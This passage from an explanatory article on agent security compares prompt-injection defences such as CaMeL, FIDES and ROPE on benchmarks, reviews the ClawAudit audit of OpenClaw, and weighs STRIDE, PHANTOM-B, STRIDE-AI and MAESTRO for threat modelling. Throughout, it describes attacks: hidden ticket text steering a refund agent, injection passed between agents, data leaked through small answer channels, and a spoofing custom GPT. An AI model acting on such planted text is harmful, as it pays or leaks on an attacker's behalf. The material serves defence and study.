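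With o4-mini-high, TACIT trailed CaMeL by more than 28 points in the workspace and 21 in Slack, although Odersky and colleagues call the two systems' task completion comparable. CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks, which shows how badly a particular combination of model and design can fail. These numbers cannot be compared directly with those for FIDES because the models differ.

### Later tests and criticisms

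AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, so *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used another model to rewrite them up to six times, with no feedback except whether each version had worked. It tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard, a filter that looks for hostile instructions, stopped all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary task completion more than any other defence on four of the five models. Ma and colleagues explain that rewording an attack doesn't help against a system that tracks where data came from, as long as the system's policies are correct. They say the same of ROPE, which accepts a sensitive argument only if its value can be traced to the user. ROPE reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points in the main tests, but several of the same researchers developed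 it, so an independent test would be useful.

The study also found that attacks work better when the user leaves more of the decision to outside content. With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user had asked the agent to do whatever a document said. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for more precise requests. "Handle this ticket" is a very imprecise request, so it leaves much of the decision to the ticket's content.

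Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models, in systems where one agent passes work to others. They split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |

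In all the remaining successful attacks, one agent put untrusted text into its message to another agent, whose planning model read the message as a trusted request. If the refund agent passed parts of a ticket to a separate e-mail agent, the hidden paragraph could make the e-mail agent's planning model write a new plan. A modified version that sends untrusted values through a separate channel, which the planning model can't read, stopped all the attacks.

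GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show any benefit from CaMeL on that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Better models seem to lessen the drop in task completion from these designs, but not eliminate it.

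AgentDojo has another flaw that affects all these comparisons. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that some attacks replace the information the agent needs. In one task the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attack overwrites the bill. The agent couldn't complete that task with any defence, so the benchmark understates how useful an agent remains under attack.

Other critics object to labels themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Agents also sometimes have a good reason to follow outside text, such as the documentation of a program they are using. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that variables reduce the problem but notes that they slow the agent down and that nobody has settled when it is safe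 to relax a label.

*Sightline* (2026) tries to estimate which inputs influenced a call, so that the framework can drop the labels from the other inputs. In its tests, the method removed more unnecessary labels than most alternatives and let no attack through an integrity policy. But an estimate can be wrong, and labels are attractive mainly because they don't depend on estimates.

### A narrow answer for the refund agent

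The refund agent can get some use out of labels if the main model receives only an order number from the ticket. Suppose Ana has three orders:

1. `find_order` returns the three orders for the account in the login session. The shop labels them as trusted, provided that no outsider can edit the product names.
2. `read_ticket` returns the ticket, and the framework hides it in a variable.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket and says which order Ana wants refunded. The framework accepts only one of the three order numbers or "none".
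4. The shop's policy allows the main model to see this answer without making its later calls untrusted.
5. The main model requests the refund, and ordinary code fills in the price and the original card.

Step 4 breaks the propagation rule on purpose. The answer came from an untrusted ticket, so strictly it is untrusted too. The justification is that it can carry very little. FIDES includes the type of an answer in its label for this purpose, and ranks yes/no below a fixed list and a fixed list below free text. The risk grows with the number of possible answers:

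| What the main model may see | Possible answers | What a hostile ticket can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, about one order | 2 | Cause or prevent that refund |
| One of Ana's three orders, or "none" | 4 | Choose which of her orders the shop refunds |
| Any letter followed by four digits | 260,000 | Name a stranger's order |
| Free text | No fixed limit | Pass the hidden paragraph on to the main model |

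With the four-answer version, the hidden paragraph can't express $4,000 or `acct_7731`. It can still cause the shop to refund a working $180 coffee machine, or turn a question about descaling into a refund. The number of questions also needs a limit, because 14 yes/no answers can encode a four-digit account number.

These remaining risks are almost the same as those `may_refund` leaves. A shop with a good authorization check would therefore gain little from using labels for `issue_refund`. Labels are more useful for `send_email`, because a confidentiality label can stop an e-mail the model wrote after reading Ben's address.

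## How well does STRIDE work for agents, and what are the alternatives?

Someone who has read about EchoLeak or the Semantic Kernel flaws can easily list the threats to the refund agent. Developers at most shops haven't, so they need a method for finding such threats before an attacker does. The most direct evidence on whether STRIDE does this for agents comes from an audit of one agent's source code.

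### ClawAudit

OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers, where it can use the shell, files, browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used STRIDE to decide which kinds of flaw their system, ClawAudit, should look for in OpenClaw's code.

They drew a data-flow diagram of OpenClaw and concentrated on three trust boundaries: where the user's input enters the agent, where the agent passes work to tools and *skills* (add-ons that users can download), and where it contacts the network. At each boundary they asked three questions:

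- What data that an attacker controls crosses the boundary?
- What privileged operation follows?
- Which component handles the step between them?

For a refund call, the first answer would be the order number, amount and destination, the second would be the payment, and the third would be the dispatcher. A developer would then know to read the dispatcher's code.

From this they derived five categories of flaw:

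| STRIDE threat | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Prompt handling | Outside text enters the prompt or memory as if it were a trusted instruction |
| Tampering | Tool and skill execution | A value from the model becomes part of a shell command |
| Elevation of privilege | Permission and isolation | A tool runs without a sandbox |
| Information disclosure | Network and communication | A password ends up in a log |
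| Spoofing | Authentication and authorization | A caller uses a function without having the right to |

Tampering appears twice because the flaws occur in different components, and a check in the prompt builder wouldn't protect the dispatcher.

Zhang and colleagues dropped denial of service because overload usually shows only while a program is running, and ClawAudit only reads code. They dropped repudiation because they considered audit logs separate from the coding flaws they were looking for. These are reasons to leave the two threats out of a code scanner, but not out of a threat model. The scanner's test data still includes 17 flaws labelled as resource exhaustion, which the researchers kept because the fix, such as adding a size limit, was visible in the code.

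The STRIDE categories also fit rather loosely. Authorization failures come under spoofing here, although Microsoft's list pairs authorization with elevation of privilege. The three questions probably contributed more to the analysis than the six categories, and a team could ask them without knowing STRIDE.

To find the flaws, the researchers wrote rules for Semgrep and CodeQL, two programs that search source code for dangerous patterns. One rule flags a folder name that OpenClaw pastes into the model's instructions without cleaning it, since an attacker could hide instructions in the name. They tested the rules on OpenClaw's advisories, its public notices of security flaws. Of 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, 446 had a fix they could trace and code that the tools could scan. They wrote the rules from the 229 published before 1 April, and collected the other 217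 only after finishing the rules.

The table shows *recall*, the share of known flaws that each tool detected:

| Tool | 229 earlier advisories | 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep with its general rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit's rules added | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL with its general rules | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit's rules added | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The rules worked about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, so they evidently capture mistakes that OpenClaw's developers keep making. But the later advisories cover only six more weeks of the same project, and the researchers haven't tried the rules on another agent.

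The recall figures are also generous, because a tool got credit for an advisory if it flagged anything in any file that the fix changed, even an unrelated line. By that measure, a rule that flagged every file would score 100%. The figures cover only published flaws, so they don't measure how many unpublished flaws the rules miss.

The improvement also doesn't show what STRIDE contributed. The general rules were written mostly for web applications, while ClawAudit's came from reading advisories about 229 flaws in the program being tested. Someone who read the same advisories without using STRIDE might have written equally good rules. Testing that would require a second set of rules, written from the same advisories by people who didn't use STRIDE.

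ClawAudit produced mostly false alarms on live code. The researchers scanned the June 2026 version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 files, and got 3,473 findings with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. One reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool, and 3 of each 25 were correct, a precision of 12%. The reviewer counted a finding as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, so some of the six may not be exploitable. At ten minutes per finding, one person would need about 14 weeks to check Semgrep's list alone. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, such as one for a sandbox that is off by default, so a team could start with those.

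The rules did worst on flaws that depend on what the developers intended. They detected 37.5% of incomplete lists of forbidden items with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. Semantic Kernel's list of dangerous names had this flaw, and code with an incomplete list looks just like code with a complete one. Similarly, no scanner could detect that a $90 refund is wrong for a $40 kettle.

### Attacks on custom GPTs

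Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied STRIDE to a live product, OpenAI's custom GPTs, in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that outside developers set up with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. The study covers cases where only the GPT is malicious, only the user is malicious, or both are.

The researchers identified 26 possible attacks, with at least two kinds for each of the six threats, and carried out 19 of them fully or partly on the real platform. They did not carry out some of the others because they wanted to avoid damaging it. Their summary table names only 15 attacks, so the total apparently counts many of them more than once, for different attackers. In one spoofing attack, a GPT presented as a tool for finding code on GitHub sent its user to a page the attacker had chosen. The screen showed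 only "Talking to github.com" because the interface displayed the site's name and not the full address.

This is good evidence that all six categories can lead people to real attacks on an LLM product. It doesn't show how many attacks the researchers missed, or whether they would have found the same ones by brainstorming. The malicious GPT is also relevant to a shop that buys a refund agent instead of building one, because the agent's diagram assumes honest developers.

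### How many threats do people miss?

Studies have measured how well STRIDE works more carefully for ordinary software than for agents. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. The average team worked for 25 hours, found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and missed 39. Precision averaged 81%, but recall was only 36%.

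The teams missed this much even though they had a checklist. STRIDE came with a catalogue of typical threats, arranged as trees, and the researchers counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalogue, applied to the system and didn't appear in the team's report. They found no particular threat that the teams kept missing, and suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and authorization controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and recall fell to 31%.

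A threat outside the catalogue didn't count as missed. The catalogue predates LLM agents, so a team could have scored 100% without considering prompt injection. For an agent, recall measured against all real threats could be even lower, unless the team works from a newer catalogue.

Results also varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The first team drew the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but across all the teams, neither diagram size nor time spent was related to the number of correct threats. The students rated the method as easy or moderately difficult and didn't seem to realize how much they had missed, so a shop can't rely on its developers' impression that they have covered everything.

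One inexpensive remedy is to have two groups work separately and combine their lists. If each group finds 36% of the threats and their misses are independent, together they would find 1 − 0.64², or about 59%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to overlook the same difficult threats.

The teams missed more denial-of-service threats than any other kind, almost three times as many as they found. About half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong, often because the threat was too vague to assess. ClawAudit leaves out both categories, so a team that models an agent should probably give them extra time.

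Switching between STRIDE variants doesn't seem to help much. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, had 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. Some considered one element at a time, as in STRIDE per element, and others considered pairs of elements that exchange data. The two groups didn't differ significantly in precision or in correct threats per hour, but the experiment couldn't establish that the variants were equivalent. The original experiment, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), had found a difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

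Both groups in the replication reported fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than threats of the other four kinds, partly because STRIDE per element assigns elevation of privilege only to processes. As a result, a long list can look thorough but omit the most expensive threat. In the refund agent's table of 95 combinations, the unauthorized refund is a single entry at the dispatcher.

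All these participants were students, and most of those in the replication were new to threat modelling. Experienced engineers would probably miss less.

### Objections to STRIDE for agents

According to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, STRIDE breaks down for agents because an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. STRIDE per element looks up threats by element type, so an agent that fits all four types has no clear row in the table.

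This is a problem if the team draws the agent as one shape. The refund agent's diagram avoids it by showing the model service as an external party, the memory as a data store and the dispatcher as a process. Shostack likewise sees no need to extend ordinary data-flow diagrams for LLMs or tool servers. Bishop Fox, which sells threat modelling, also describes a simple travel assistant that only reads from and writes to an internal database. Replacing the assistant with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, and the company considers STRIDE sufficient in that case.

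A team that buys a closed product may not be able to see its parts. The team can then draw the whole agent as an external party and distrust all its output. Bishop Fox reports that some organizations similarly treat their own agents as insider threats from the start.

A data-flow diagram can cover an agent even though the model chooses its path at run time, because the diagram shows where data *can* go, not the order in which it goes there. This answers another objection, made by Ken Huang in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), that older methods struggle with unpredictable, autonomous behaviour because nobody can draw the agent's path in advance. With four tools, a sequence of five calls can take 4⁵ = 1,024 forms, more than any team will review. All of them pass through the same arrow from the dispatcher to the tools, so a check there applies to each call, whatever came before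 it. The refund agent's threat model also assumes that the model can request anything, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the model will do.

That reply is weaker for an agent like OpenClaw. An arrow from a shell leads to every file and network address the computer can reach, so the diagram is accurate but doesn't help the team much. If users can install new skills, the diagram may also be out of date the same day. The team has to limit what the shell and the skills can reach, and model those limits.

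Multi-step attacks are harder to address. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), by a consultant who reviews agent designs, describes a review of an office assistant in which every component passes. The mailbox requires a login, a filter checks retrieved documents, access to the model is controlled, and the tools are on an approved list. An attack like EchoLeak would still succeed, because each step uses the system as its developers intended.

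That review is partly at fault, because its entry for the model covers who can access the model but not what the model's output can cause. A reviewer who distrusted the output would have asked where the assistant's answer goes, and might have noticed that an image in it can send data to the network. Even then, some combinations of actions would pass, such as two $90 refunds that together exceed the limit for approval.

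Schneider's remedy is to apply STRIDE to the whole attack path. He starts from each place where an attacker's text can enter, follows it through planning, tools, memory and other agents, and draws the most dangerous paths as trees. He also checks each type of session for Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, takes in text from outsiders and can send data out. The refund agent meets all three conditions because it reads order records, takes in tickets and can call `send_email`. Fixing the recipient of every e-mail removes most of its ability to send data out.

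Some evidence supports working through scenarios. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that begins with an analysis of the assets and explores the diagram by scenario. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority threats. The study had only 15 participants, from two automotive organizations, and the asset analysis may explain the difference just as well as the scenarios do.

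None of STRIDE's categories covers bias or over-reliance. If the refund agent turns down more customers who write in broken English, nobody has impersonated anyone, changed any data or gained any rights, so a team could work through all 95 combinations without noticing. STRIDE is a list of security threats and was never meant to cover unfair decisions, so the shop has to use another method to look for them.

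### Lists written for language models

PHANTOM-B, which Shostack published in July 2026, is meant to fill that gap. It is a list of eight prompts for the parts of a system that call an LLM, while STRIDE still applies to the whole system. The table applies PHANTOM-B to the refund agent and includes the nearest STRIDE threat for comparison.

| Prompt | In the refund agent | Nearest STRIDE threat |
|---|---|---|
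| Prompt injection | A hidden paragraph asks for $4,000 | Elevation of privilege |
| Hallucination | The agent promises a guarantee that doesn't exist | None |
| Anthropomorphization | A developer writes "never overpay" in the instructions and expects the model to obey like an employee | None |
| Non-explainability | The shop can't explain why the agent refused a refund | Repudiation, in part |
| Training issues | A planted phrase triggers refunds | Tampering |
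| Over-reliance | Nobody ever reads the agent's e-mails | None |
| Missing security engineering | `find_order` returns any customer's orders | Any of the six |
| Biases | Customers who write in broken English get fewer refunds | None |

Half of PHANTOM-B's prompts have no real equivalent in STRIDE, and most of those concern people's decisions about the model as much as the model itself. It deliberately contains no defences, and it leaves out threats that matter only to companies that train models. Shostack rates it as easy to learn and use, but he reports no trial, and his company sells threat-modelling training and consulting. He suggests that teams try it and decide for themselves, which would take little effort.

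Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six letters but give them new meanings:

| Threat | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Refund-agent threat outside that meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone imitates a trusted model service | A customer forges a tool call |
| Tampering | Someone poisons the training data or the model | Someone edits the agent's memory |
| Repudiation | Nobody can trace an output to its source | A customer denies requesting a refund |
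| Information disclosure | Someone reconstructs training data from the model's answers | An e-mail contains a stranger's address |
| Denial of service | Someone sends requests that are expensive to answer | The payment service goes down |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gets the model past its safety training | The dispatcher pays an unauthorized refund |

The last row is the most worrying because a model can produce a fraudulent refund call without breaking any safety rule, so a team that looked only for jailbreaks could miss it. It is therefore safer to use STRIDE-AI's meanings alongside the original ones than in place of them.

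Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz used a small model, Llama-3-8b, to build a test chatbot that answered questions about an invented company and read customers' e-mails. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each. After they stripped markup from retrieved documents and put markers around the e-mails, the attack success rate fell from 80% to 15%.

This experiment tested the two defences, not how well STRIDE-AI finds threats. An attack counted as successful if the model left its assigned topic, revealed its instructions or wrote something prohibited, so the result doesn't measure privileged actions. The researchers acknowledge that one sandbox test can't show how the method works elsewhere. A more informative trial, modelled on Mbaka and Tuma's, would have two groups analyse the same agent, one with STRIDE and one with STRIDE-AI, and count how many known attacks each group found.

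### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, which Huang introduced on the Cloud Security Alliance's website in February 2025, organizes threats by where they occur. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other applications

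Each layer has its own list of threats, and the team also considers how the layers affect each other. This adds threats that the refund agent's diagram leaves out, such as a compromised software library, a hijacked server, or a monitoring tool that leaks customer data. It also covers groups of interacting agents, which Huang thinks STRIDE handles poorly. He argues for MAESTRO largely by comparing the topics it covers with those covered by six older methods. That comparison can show that a method's list omits a topic, but not that teams overlook the topic in practice.

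The layers can also separate a threat from its remedy. Huang puts the misuse of an agent's tools in layer 7, but the dispatcher that should prevent it is part of the framework, in layer 3. His list of layer 3 threats includes malicious libraries and badly handled user input but omits frameworks that act on unchecked model output. A developer who read only layer 3 could therefore miss the main threat to the refund agent.

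MAESTRO and STRIDE can classify the same problem differently. In one of Bishop Fox's examples, a flight-booking agent can write to the database of travel approvals, so an attacker might get it to approve a trip. Bishop Fox classifies this as excessive permissions in layer 4 of MAESTRO and as tampering in STRIDE. Under either label, the fix is to give the agent read-only access. Schneider uses MAESTRO more narrowly, as a checklist at the end of a review to see whether he has forgotten a layer.
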